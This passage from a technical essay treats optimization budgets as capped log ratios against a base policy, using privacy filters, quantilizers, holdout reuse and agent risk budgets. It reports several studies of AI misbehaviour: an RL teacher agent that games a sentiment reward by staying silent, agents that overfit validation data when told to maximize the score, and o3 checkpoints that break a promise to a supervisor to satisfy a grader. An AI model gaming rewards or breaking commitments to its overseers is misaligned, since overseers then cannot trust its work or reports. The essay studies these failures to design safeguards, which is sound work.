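Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, had already found a simpler rule. At any fixed order λ, Rényi limits chosen along the way just add up. If their sum is at most B on every history, the whole session has a Rényi divergence of at most B. To see why, let Lₜ be the loss at step t and ρₜ its Rényi limit, which may depend on everything that has happened before. By the definition of the divergence, given any past,

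average of e^((λ−1)(Lₜ − ρₜ)) ≤ 1.

If each factor averages at most 1 whatever came before, then so does the product of all of them. Since the ρs add up to at most B on every history, it follows that

average of e^((λ−1)(L₁ + … + Lₖ)) ≤ e^((λ−1)B),

which is the claim. The proof uses no property of privacy losses that log ratios lack, so it applies equally to an optimizing rule and its base distribution. An optimization budget in Rényi divergence therefore allows adaptive spending for free.

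Feldman and Zrnic use their rule to keep a separate account for each person. Someone whose income is close to the neighbourhood average hardly affects a published average, so that query should use little of that person's budget. The analysis drops each person when their budget runs out. An optimizer can conserve its budget in a similar way by deducting what the decision it actually faces uses, instead of the most that any decision it might have faced would have used.

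### Where adaptivity does cost something

Dong and colleagues trace the extra loss from choosing exponential mechanisms one by one, even with fixed limits, to the bounded-range property. This property fixes the length of the interval that contains the log ratio but not its position. If most of the interval lies above zero, the worst case is a small chance of a large loss. If most of it lies below zero, the worst case is a small loss that is nearly certain. An analyst who sees the running total can choose queries of the first kind when the total is far from some threshold and queries of the second kind when it is close. This isn't possible when all the queries are submitted at once.

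Tilts offer the same two options. Boosting one rare, high-scoring action seldom raises the log ratio but raises it a lot when it does, while suppressing one rare, low-scoring action raises it slightly almost every time. Dong and colleagues can quickly compute the exact total for a batch of identical limits. Their exact formula for the adaptive case is recursive and too slow to compute even for moderately long series, so they rely on upper bounds.

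*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of when an analyst can choose queries adaptively without extra privacy loss. It starts with the most obvious filter for exact accounting, which computes the full loss distribution of all the queries so far plus the next one, and allows the next one if the result fits the budget. Suppose an analyst runs query A and may then run either A again or B. The filter checks "A, then A" and "A, then B", and both fit. But the analyst can choose between them after seeing the first answer. If a second A reveals more after some answers and B reveals more after others, this strategy can exceed the budget even though neither fixed sequence does.

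Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this filter is safe for every budget only if, for any two combinations of the permitted queries, one reveals at least as much as the other in every respect. There is then always a single worst next query, so an analyst gains nothing by switching between queries. Queries that add normal noise meet this condition. Queries with δ = 0 don't, because one strong query can reveal more than two weaker ones in some respects and less in others, and the filter can fail once there are three or more queries. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) reports a similar failure for noisy updates on random batches, the kind used to train VaultGemma. VaultGemma's total is unaffected because its noise settings were fixed in advance.

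For symmetric queries, which are equally revealing in both directions, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only with the logarithms of the number of rounds and of 1/δ. A remedy is to track how much of the privacy budget remains instead of how much has been used. After each query, the filter sets a new remainder such that the new remainder and the query together fit inside the old remainder. Regehr and colleagues prove that every filter of this kind is valid, and that the earlier filters based on ε, on Rényi divergence and on normal noise all work this way. By choosing the remainder more carefully, they get about 57% more small queries out of a normal-noise budget than the older filter allowed. In the limit of small queries and a large budget, that is as many as an analyst with a fixed plan could ask.

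| What the account records | Extra cost of choosing amounts along the way |
|---|---|
| Sum of the εs, or of the largest log ratios | None |
| Rényi divergence at a fixed order | None |
| Exact loss distribution, for queries that add normal noise | None |
| Exact loss distribution, for symmetric queries in general | At most a logarithmic factor |

### A procedure for an optimizer

These results suggest a filter for an optimizing agent. The version here is a new construction. It starts with a budget of B nats for the log ratio of the whole history and follows four steps at each decision.

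1. Work out the distribution that the optimizer would like to sample from, and the largest log ratio between it and the base distribution in the present situation.
2. Compare this log ratio with the remainder.
3. If it fits, sample an action from the optimizer's distribution. If not, weaken the optimization until it fits, or sample from the base policy, which costs nothing.
4. Charge the account and record the new remainder.

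The fourth step can count either the largest log ratio or the log ratio of the action that came up. Privacy filters count the limit on the loss, because the actual loss usually depends on confidential records and an account based on it could reveal them. An optimizer's log ratios are not secret, so this problem doesn't arise. Counting the actual log ratios still limits the total, because they add up to the log ratio of the history and the check in the second step keeps this sum from exceeding B whichever action comes up. No history therefore becomes more than e^B times as likely as under the base.

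Suppose a purchasing agent's base policy is to choose as the company's buyers used to, and it has a total budget of 2 nats for five decisions, which allows a factor of 7.4.

First the agent picks a paper supplier with a 0.5-quantilizer, at a log ratio of 0.69 nats. Next it chooses between two carriers that the buyers used equally often. It raises its preferred carrier's probability to 80%, but the draw gives the other one, whose log ratio is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. After news of a delay, the agent wants to choose a replacement machine with a 0.2-quantilizer, at 1.61, and then an insurer with a 0.25-quantilizer, at 1.39. Finally it chooses between two equally common warehouses, raises its favourite's probability to 60% and draws it.

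| Decision | Largest log ratio | Actual log ratio, if the agent optimizes | Remainder when charging the largest | Remainder when charging the actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Carrier | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.84 | 2.22 |
| Machine | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.84 (base policy) | 0.61 |
| Insurer | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.84 (base policy) | 0.61 (base policy) |
| Warehouse | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

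If the agent charges the largest log ratios, it doesn't have enough left in its account to optimize the choice of machine. Its history ends up 2 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.96 times as likely as under the base policy, although the account shows 1.35 nats used. If it charges actual log ratios, the unlucky draw of the carrier returns 0.92 nats to the account, which leaves enough to optimize the choice of machine. That history is 4.8 times as likely as under the base policy, still within the limit of 7.4. For the insurer, the agent could also have used a weaker quantilizer with q = 0.54, which would have used up what was left in the account.

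Charging actual log ratios helps more over a long series, because small tilts then no longer need a δ. With a limit of 5 nats for 10,000 decisions, a running account lets the designer use tilts of η = 0.05, more than three times as strong as those fixed in advance, and gain about 42 points instead of 12. By a normal approximation, the account reaches its limit in about one series in 200, and the agent then follows the base policy for the rest of that series. Ranking complete series, where that is possible, still gains about twice as much as the running account.

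After a run of negative log ratios, the remainder can rise above its starting value, B, and the agent can then depart more sharply from the base than B alone would allow. The limit on the whole series, assessed before the first choice, still holds. The probability that the remainder ever rises c nats above B is at most e^−c, or about one in 22,000 for 10 nats. A designer who wants to prevent such increases can cap the remainder at B, which only makes the procedure more cautious.

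### When the base policy is only an estimate

The procedure needs the largest log ratio after every history, including histories nobody anticipated, because an agent that chooses adaptively can steer towards the exceptions to a limit that holds only in typical situations. The account also needs the base policy's true probabilities in each situation. Software can compute these if the base policy is a language model, but if it is what a trusted person would do, the designer usually has only an imitation learned from records.

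*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that limiting how far an optimizer departs from an imitation of a person can fail to limit how far it departs from the person. Training teaches an imitator to give a fair probability to whatever the person does, but does much less to lower the probability of things the person would never do. Suppose the imitator gives one such action a one-in-a-thousand chance. The account would record a log ratio of zero for an optimizer that copies the imitator exactly, but the optimizer's divergence from the person would be infinite.

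The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where a careful imitator should keep many possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized imitator that mixes the predictions of all computable models and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. Any model of the person has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the highest possible reward. Both fit the records equally well, because their predictions have been the same so far. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. An optimizer can therefore wait for the event and then behave like the twin, which adds about 14 nats to the total once, however long the behaviour lasts.

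More training data hardly helps, because although it rules out events that have already occurred, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

If the imitator gives the twin's behaviour a probability of 2^−20, the choice of measure matters for budgets below 14 nats, as it does for other rare actions. A KL budget of 5 nats allows the behaviour with a probability of about 2 in 5, while a cap of 5 nats on the largest log ratio allows it with a probability of about 1 in 7,000. But even this cap allows a multiple of the imitator's probability, which could be wrong, since the trusted person might never behave that way.

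In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as the base policy and trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and these scores were the agent's reward. The agent's design kept the total KL for a 256-token conversation within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

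With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, but later ones used almost none because the base model then gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as the judge, preferred the untuned teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

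Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly answer a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is a simple behavior regardless of how much reward it earns. But it does support limiting the total rather than the amount per token. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, the average per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

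The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It considers every model of the person that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If the threshold for plausibility is low enough, the correct model is among the plausible ones with high probability. As long as it is, the account can only overstate the departure from the person. An action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, so taking it would exceed any finite budget.

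In earlier work, Michael Cohen and others proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test one. Their result is a reason to take the fallback in the four-step procedure literally. In a situation unlike anything in the records, the agent should hand the decision to the person instead of sampling from the imitation.

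### When harm depends on states

The log ratio of a history can grow far more than the harm does. Suppose a delivery robot takes one of two paths each day, and the base policy picks each path half the time. A rule that always takes the left path uses 0.69 nats a day, or 69 nats over 100 days. But if the only possible harm is disturbing the people who live along a path, the rule at most doubles it, because the robot takes the left path twice as often as it would under the base policy.

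Quantilal policies build on this observation. They extend quantilizers to a Markov decision process, which is a model with a finite set of states where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The hidden harm is a penalty P(s) for being in state s, added up over time, usually with less weight on later times. Write Z(s) for the weighted share of time that a policy spends in state s. Then

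expected harm = sum over s of Z(s) · P(s),

so a policy's expected harm exceeds the base policy's by at most the largest ratio between their shares in any state. The quantilal policy is the one that maximizes

expected reward − h · (largest ratio of shares),

where h is the designer's upper limit on the base policy's expected harm. When the weight on later times falls by a constant factor per step, this policy needs only the current state to choose an action, and a computer can find it in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. In general, it doesn't amount to sampling from a top fraction of actions, because the agent can't choose the shares freely. It has to pass through some states to reach others.

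This partly answers Taylor's question about which conditions on costs would make budgets less restrictive. The costs no longer have to come from separate games, since an action may lead to harm much later through the states it makes more likely. The ratio of shares is never larger than the largest ratio for whole histories, so a quantilal policy is never more restricted than an agent with the same limit on histories.

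The assumption excludes harm from a combination of states that are each harmless alone. If the robot wears a rut into the left path by using it every day, the harm depends on the whole sequence. The designer can add the number of consecutive trips to the state, but the base policy reaches "100 trips on the left in a row" with probability 2^−100, so the logarithm of the ratio for that state is again the full 69 nats. Taylor's trading agent, which could spell out a program in its trades, is a similar case. Its state would have to include the file that records the trades, and the advantage over the account of histories would disappear.

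To use a quantilal policy, the designer must also know how actions change the state and how often the base policy visits each state, while the running account of histories needs only the probabilities of actions. Because a share of time is a property of the whole policy, the designer has to settle the policy before the agent starts and cannot check how much of the budget remains as the agent acts.

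## A case where the method works: reusing a test set

Developers of machine-learning models usually set aside some labelled data, called a test set or holdout, and judge each model by its score on that data. The score is a proxy for accuracy on the whole population the data came from, which a finite sample can only estimate. If developers keep adjusting models to raise the score, they will eventually fit chance features of the sample. Reusing a test set appears to be the only setting in which differential privacy's composition theorems already limit optimization against a proxy.

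Test scores can become misleading when analysts use earlier scores to choose later models. Suppose the test set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score of a model fixed in advance differs from its true accuracy by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²n), where n is the number of questions. Even with a million such models, there is at least a 97% chance that every score is within three percentage points of the model's true accuracy. But an analyst could submit 1,000 models that answer at random, reverse the answers of each one that scored below 50%, and combine them all by majority vote. The combined model would score about 60% on the test set but only 50% on new questions.

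In general, exact scores stay reliable for adaptive questions only if the sample grows in proportion to the number of questions, as Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) explain in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. If the questions are fixed in advance, the sample only has to grow with the logarithm of that number.

### The transfer theorem

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) found a better method in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They consider statistical queries, which ask for the population average of some function with values between 0 and 1. A model's error rate is one example. A mechanism holds the sample and answers the queries. They proved a transfer theorem: if the mechanism is differentially private and its answers are close to the sample averages, then with high probability they are also close to the population averages, even if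 each query depends on all the earlier answers.

The theorem requires no assumptions about how the analyst chooses queries. Anything computed only from the output of a private algorithm is itself private, a property called closure under post-processing. Since the analyst sees the sample only through private answers, each new query is also the output of a private algorithm. Older notions of stability also limited how much one record could affect a result, but they were not closed under post-processing and did not compose.

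The core of the proof is an exchange of one record. Let φ be a query that an algorithm with δ = 0 produces from the sample, and let x be one record in that sample. Now replace x in the algorithm's input with a fresh record from the population. By the definition of privacy, the expected value of φ(x) before the replacement was at most e^ε times its value afterwards. After the replacement φ no longer depends on x, so x is as good as a new draw from the population. Therefore

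expected sample average of φ ≤ e^ε · expected population average of φ.

This is the quantilizer's cost bound with a query in place of the cost. At ε = 0.05, the sample average exceeds the population average by at most about five percentage points in expectation.

An analyst with thousands of queries needs more than a bound on the expected gap, because a few bad answers could do all the damage. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, get a stronger result from a quantity they call max-information. It is the largest log ratio between the probability of a sample given the result of the analysis and the probability of that sample beforehand. If it is at most B nats, with an allowance of β for exceptions, then

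Pr[bad event] ≤ e^B · Pr[bad event if the result came from another sample] + β.

An optimization budget gives a bound of exactly this form. The base distribution pairs each result with a fresh sample, so no result can be overfitted to its sample. Max-information also adds up over adaptive steps, as log ratios do over a history.

To see how privacy limits B, take any possible result. By Bayes' rule, the log ratio for a sample equals the logarithm of how much more likely the result is on that sample than on average. Changing one record changes this number by at most ε. Changing all n could change it by εn, but the records are independent, so their effects mostly cancel and the typical size is only about ε√n. The exact bound is

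B ≤ ε²n/2 + ε · √(n ln(2/β)/2).

For 10,000 records, ε = 0.05 and a β of one in a million, B is about 26 nats. On a fresh sample of that size, the chance of an error above five percentage points is at most 2e^−50. Multiplying that bound by e^26 gives less than one in a billion, so almost all the remaining risk is β. Without the cancellation, B would be 500 nats and the bound would be useless.

### How composition saves data

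Suppose the mechanism adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each sample average. One person can change an average by at most 1/n, so each answer has a ρ of 1/(2n²σ²) in concentrated privacy. After k answers the total is k/(2n²σ²), which corresponds to an ε of roughly √k/(nσ), leaving out logarithms. The transfer theorem needs both the noise and ε to be no larger than about τ, the error the analyst will accept. That requires

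n ≈ √k/τ².

The square root comes from advanced composition. Under basic composition, n would have to grow in proportion to k, and the mechanism would be no better than collecting fresh data for every question.

The original proof required a sample size that grows as √k/τ^2.5, and Bassily and colleagues improved this to √k/τ². For errors of one percentage point, the improvement reduces the required sample about tenfold. Their proof uses a hypothetical monitor that runs the entire analysis on many independent samples and outputs the worst query from any of them. The monitor is also private, by post-processing, so the exchange argument limits its expected error. If a single analysis failed more than rarely, the monitor would almost always find a bad query, and its expected error would exceed this limit. Bassily and colleagues also show that limiting only the KL divergence between outputs on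 neighbouring datasets controls the average error but can leave rare large errors. The same can happen when an optimization budget is measured in KL.

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof with better constants. In the proof, the sample is discarded after the last answer and a new one is drawn from the distribution of samples conditional on those answers. The new sample and the answers have the same joint distribution as the old pair, so the answers must also be accurate on the new sample. This is possible only if the answers are close to the average over all such samples. Privacy keeps that average within e^ε − 1 of the population average, because the answers reveal little about any single record. The theorem adds these two gaps to bound the distance between the answers and the population average.

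The table applies their formula, requiring a 95% probability that all answers are within ten points of the truth. It compares the result with the simplest alternative, splitting the data and using a fresh part for each question.

| Adaptive questions | Records needed with splitting | Records needed with private noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 million | 930,000 |

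Private noise helps only for long series and large samples, even with the improved constants. The threshold was much higher with the earlier proofs, and Jung and colleagues give this as a major reason the theory had had little impact on practice.

### The reusable holdout

An analyst often needs the holdout only to check whether a result from the training data is real. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The analyst can use the training data freely but can access the holdout only through Thresholdout. The algorithm starts with a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B for the number of times it may report overfitting. It adds random noise to T before the first query, then handles each query as follows.

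1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and compare the difference with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average. The budget stays the same.
4. If it is larger, return the holdout average with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

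All the noise comes from Laplace distributions. The whole session is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn), however many queries the analyst asks, because only the answers in the fourth step use the budget. Advanced composition gives a second bound that grows with √B. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n². Similarly, decisions left to the base policy use none of an optimizer's budget.

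Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data with no signal. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records with 10,000 variables, and coin flips decided the labels, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. Their analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The classifier was a vote among the 500 of these variables with the strongest correlations in the training set.

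With an ordinary holdout, this classifier had a reported accuracy of over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. Chance alone explains this figure. About 500 of the 10,000 variables, or one in 20, pass the selection by luck. Their average correlation with the label is about 0.015 in each half, and the combined vote of 500 variables with correlations that small agrees with the label about 63% of the time. The holdout doesn't reveal the problem because the analyst has already used it to choose the variables.

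When the same analyst worked through Thresholdout with T = 0.04, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate, off by at most about four points. The classifier's actual score on the holdout also showed essentially no overfitting. In another test, 20 of the variables had a weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection didn't come just from hiding everything.

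The experiment succeeded with far less data than the theorem requires. With the published constants, the theorem requires about two million holdout records for 10,000 queries, errors of at most ten points, 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted query. Dwork and colleagues also used less noise than in their proof, and drew it from a normal distribution instead of a Laplace distribution. Their result is evidence that the method works against this analyst, but the guarantee against every analyst applies only to much larger samples.

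### How many questions a sample can answer

An efficient method that adds differentially private noise can answer roughly n² adaptive queries to a fixed accuracy using a test set of n examples. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can answer many more than n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², so in the worst case differential privacy is nearly as good as any efficient method can be.

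Both proofs construct an analyst who recovers the sample from the mechanism's answers. The analyst uses fingerprinting codes, which film distributors could use to mark each customer's copy so that a pirated version reveals who leaked it. In the proofs, records take the place of customers, and accurate answers reveal which records the mechanism holds. Once the analyst knows nearly the whole sample, it can easily write a query whose answer on the sample differs from its answer on the population. The proofs assume that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does, because they use encryption to hide from the mechanism how the queries behave outside its sample.

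A mechanism with unlimited computing power can answer exponentially many queries if the records have few attributes. But if each record has about n² attributes, it can answer at most roughly n² queries. Genetic studies are an example of the second case, because they cover millions of positions in the genome but only hundreds of patients.

In the proofs of these theorems, the analyst already knows the population and asks questions only to make the mechanism fail. Real analysts want to learn something, and their questions may be much less damaging.

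### What happens in practice

Dwork and colleagues cited competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. Contestants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on one test set, while a second, unused set decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) systematically compares the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. This study outweighs the earlier examples because they were individual cases.

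Image recognition shows a similar pattern. When other researchers built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new data, not to reuse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that the ranking of ImageNet models hardly changed. The results for automated tuning of a model's settings are less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that excessive tuning did some harm in about 40% of runs.

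One explanation is that successful strategies are simple. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this with AI agents that develop models on their own. An explorer agent improved a model using its scores on a validation set, which served as the holdout. Another agent compressed the winning strategy into a short prompt, and a fresh agent had to reproduce the result from only that prompt and the training data. Across eight datasets, prompts of 32 tokens preserved most of the performance. A short prompt can carry little information about the validation set, so it leaves little room for overfitting.

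Bertran and colleagues also limited what the explorer could learn by giving it only one bit after each attempt, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. The agents did as well with this feedback as with full scores, or better. This limit is a budget in bits and requires no added noise. With at most 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 validation records, the number of possible feedback sequences is small enough to guarantee an error of at most 4.7 points with 95% confidence.

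But the same agents overfitted badly when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce it from a short prompt. The low overfitting in ordinary research is therefore weak evidence that a system will avoid overfitting when it optimizes the score as hard as it can.

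An algorithm called the Ladder limits overfitting to a test set by publishing a new score only when a model clearly beats the record. Developers who respond only to clear records get much the same protection without the algorithm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria and users can weight them differently, because many more models can then be the best at something. With a single criterion, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k, as it does for general adaptive queries.

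They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. Every submission sent each question to one of two existing models at random, and the final entry combined these choices by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard revealed a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. With that version, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials on average. The average fell to 49% when the leaderboard showed only new overall records. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

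None of these protections applies if the test questions leak. The transfer theorem assumes that the analyst learns about the holdout only through the private answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes models that reached high leaderboard scores after training on public test data but lacked comparable general ability.

### Why sampling error is a special kind of error

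The method works because a test score's error is sampling noise, to which each record contributes an independent share of at most 1/n. A large error requires many records to deviate in the same direction, which is exponentially unlikely in a fresh sample. Doubling the sample to 20,000 records lowers the earlier limit on the chance of a five-point error from 2e^−50 to 2e^−100. A designer can therefore allow an analyst dozens of nats of dependence on the sample and still have a strong guarantee. The limited range of the scores also matters, because a few records with heavy-tailed errors could otherwise dominate the average.

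The method does not help when the proxy is systematically wrong. Suppose a grader marks confident answers as correct even when they are false, and overstates a model's accuracy by ten points. The overstatement appears in every fresh sample, so the bad event already has a probability close to one before any optimization, and a limit on the log ratio cannot make it rare. More records only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The transfer theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the reported score is close to the grader's average over the population, which is itself ten points too high.

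The new ImageNet test sets are a practical example. The drop in accuracy on them came mostly from a change in the data, so no amount of differentially private noise on the old test set would have prevented it.

Many proxies contain both kinds of error. Some of the error in a scoring model trained on the ratings of 10,000 people comes from who happened to take part. More raters would shrink that error, and private training could limit how far an optimizer exploits it. But if most people prefer confident answers, the scoring model will learn that preference from any sample of raters, and an optimizer can exploit it just as well under a strict privacy budget.

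## Setting the total and checking whether useful work fits within it

A budget multiplies whatever risk the base policy already carries, so its size has to follow from that risk. Let h be the probability that the base policy causes a catastrophe at some point in the series, and τ the highest probability the designer will tolerate. A total of B nats, with a failure allowance of δ, keeps the risk within the tolerance if

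e^B · h + δ ≤ τ, which means B ≤ ln((τ − δ)/h).

Suppose the base policy causes a catastrophe once in a billion decisions, the agent makes 1,000 decisions, and the designer tolerates a risk of one in 10,000. Then h is about one in a million. With δ = 0, the factor e^B can be as high as 100, so the total B is 4.6 nats. With that total, the agent can either pick from the best 1% of options once and follow the base policy the rest of the time, or discard the worst 0.46% of options at every decision. A δ of one in a million would lower the total by only 0.01 nats.

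Adding up the risks of single decisions gives h only for catastrophes that one decision can cause. If harmless-looking decisions can combine into a catastrophe, the designer also has to include the base probability of such a combination.

### How many decisions a task takes

Doubling the number of decisions doubles h, which lowers the total by 0.69 nats. In this example, the base policy alone uses up the tolerance at 100,000 decisions.

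For coding agents, a natural unit of decision is the tool call, such as running a command or editing a file. In SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection of logs from two coding agents, sessions average 92 tool calls, with a median of 23 and a 99th percentile of 1,262. *TraceDance* (2026) reports averages of 52 per session for Claude Code and 22 for another agent, OpenClaw. People don't approve each tool call in advance. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that each prompt leads to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100, and that Claude makes about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the work.

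With the same risk per decision and the same tolerance, a session of average length in SyFI's data leaves 7.0 nats, and one at the 99th percentile leaves 4.4. Longer projects leave less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. An agent that made one tool call every ten seconds for that long would make 10,800 decisions, which would leave 2.2 nats.

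The tolerance also has to cover every copy of the agent. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that with a billion users, a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times. If a company runs a million sessions of average length, the base policy in the example causes an average of 0.09 catastrophes in total, about 900 times the tolerance. The company would need a base policy roughly a thousand times safer before it could optimize at all.

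### The base policy's success rate limits what the budget can buy

The cap that limits harm also limits success. Let s be the probability that the base policy completes the task. No rule within the budget makes any event more than e^B times as likely, and completing the task is an event like any other. To succeed with probability r, the agent therefore needs e^B to be at least r/s, and so

harm that the guarantee allows = e^B · h ≥ r · h/s.

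For near-certain success, the guaranteed upper bound on harm is the base policy's risk, h, divided by its success rate, s. The ratio of success to this bound is always at most s/h, the ratio the base policy already has.

The agent can reach this limit by simulating the base policy until a run succeeds and then carrying out that run. This makes successful histories 1/s times as likely and gives all others zero probability. An operator could instead let the base policy keep trying in the real world until it succeeds. That takes 1/s attempts on average, each with a risk h of catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is also h/s. Judged by the guarantee alone, the optimizer is no safer than repeated real-world attempts. In practice it may be much safer, because if catastrophes are independent of success, the selected run has the same risk h as an ordinary run.

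Changing the measure doesn't help. Vijayavallabh's threshold for protected passages also applies here, so guaranteeing success requires at least ln(1/s) nats under KL divergence and under Rényi divergence of every order. Those measures also protect less against rare harms.

If the base policy completes a task only once in a million tries, near-certain success requires 13.8 nats. With h at one in a million, the guaranteed limit on the probability of harm is then 1, which gives no protection. The tolerance permits 4.6 nats, and within that budget the agent succeeds at most once in 10,000 tries. Near-certain success would fit within the tolerance only if the base policy's risk were no more than one in 10 billion over the series, or one in 10 trillion per decision.

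The base policy's odds of success can easily be this low on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time, s is about one in a million. Even if it gets each step right 99% of the time, s is one in 23,000 for a 1,000-step task, and making success nearly certain takes 10 nats.

These figures assume that one mistake ruins the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the chance of completing a dangerous task depends on what a failure erases, and the same arithmetic applies to useful tasks. Suppose a task has three steps, the base policy passes each in one attempt out of 100, and a series allows 1,000 attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the base policy finishes in about one series out of 1,000, and near-certain success needs 6.9 nats of optimization. If the agent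 keeps each step it has passed, the base policy finishes 99.7% of the time and needs almost no optimization. Saving progress can therefore replace much of the optimization, but it also makes any catastrophe that requires several rare steps more likely.

### Better base policies and what they may contain

The obvious way to satisfy the inequality is to raise s, the base policy's chance of success. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick manage to make coffee in half of their attempts. An agent that uses their behaviour as its base policy needs only 0.69 nats to succeed nearly every time. If the base policy were random motor signals, no reasonable budget would be enough. The base policy supplies most of the competence, and improving it uses none of the budget, because the budget covers only departures from the base policy.

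A base policy that gives better answers can also carry more risk. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model to answer as a good and extremely capable person. The answers improve, but the model might play a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. Prompting the model this way helps only if h rises by a smaller factor than s.

A designer can also have the agent concentrate its nats on the steps where they matter, but this can't bring the total below ln(1/s), because the inequality covers every way of distributing them. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base policy gets each of three steps right 10% of the time and each of the others 99.9% of the time. Near-certain success takes 6.9 nats, and the 17 easy steps account for only 0.02 of them. An agent that discards weak options at every step, instead of judging whole series of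 steps, wastes part of its budget, and concentrating the nats removes this waste.

More seriously, a better base policy may contain optimization that nobody recorded. If a company trains a model hard against a grader and then designates the result as the base policy, the recorded total starts at zero even though training has already pushed the model towards whatever the grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found such a shift in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed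 to finish a coding task.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training across 14 coding evaluations that measured only harmless style choices, while preferences between other authorities changed little. The growth was weaker and less certain on some of these evaluations.

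For an optimization budget, this means the effect of training on the base policy's risk can depend on what the model believes about its grader. Later versions of a model usually complete more tasks, so they seem like better base policies. But a safety test that resembles a graded exercise in honesty might find the 9% and miss the 87%.

### How hard the base risk is to know

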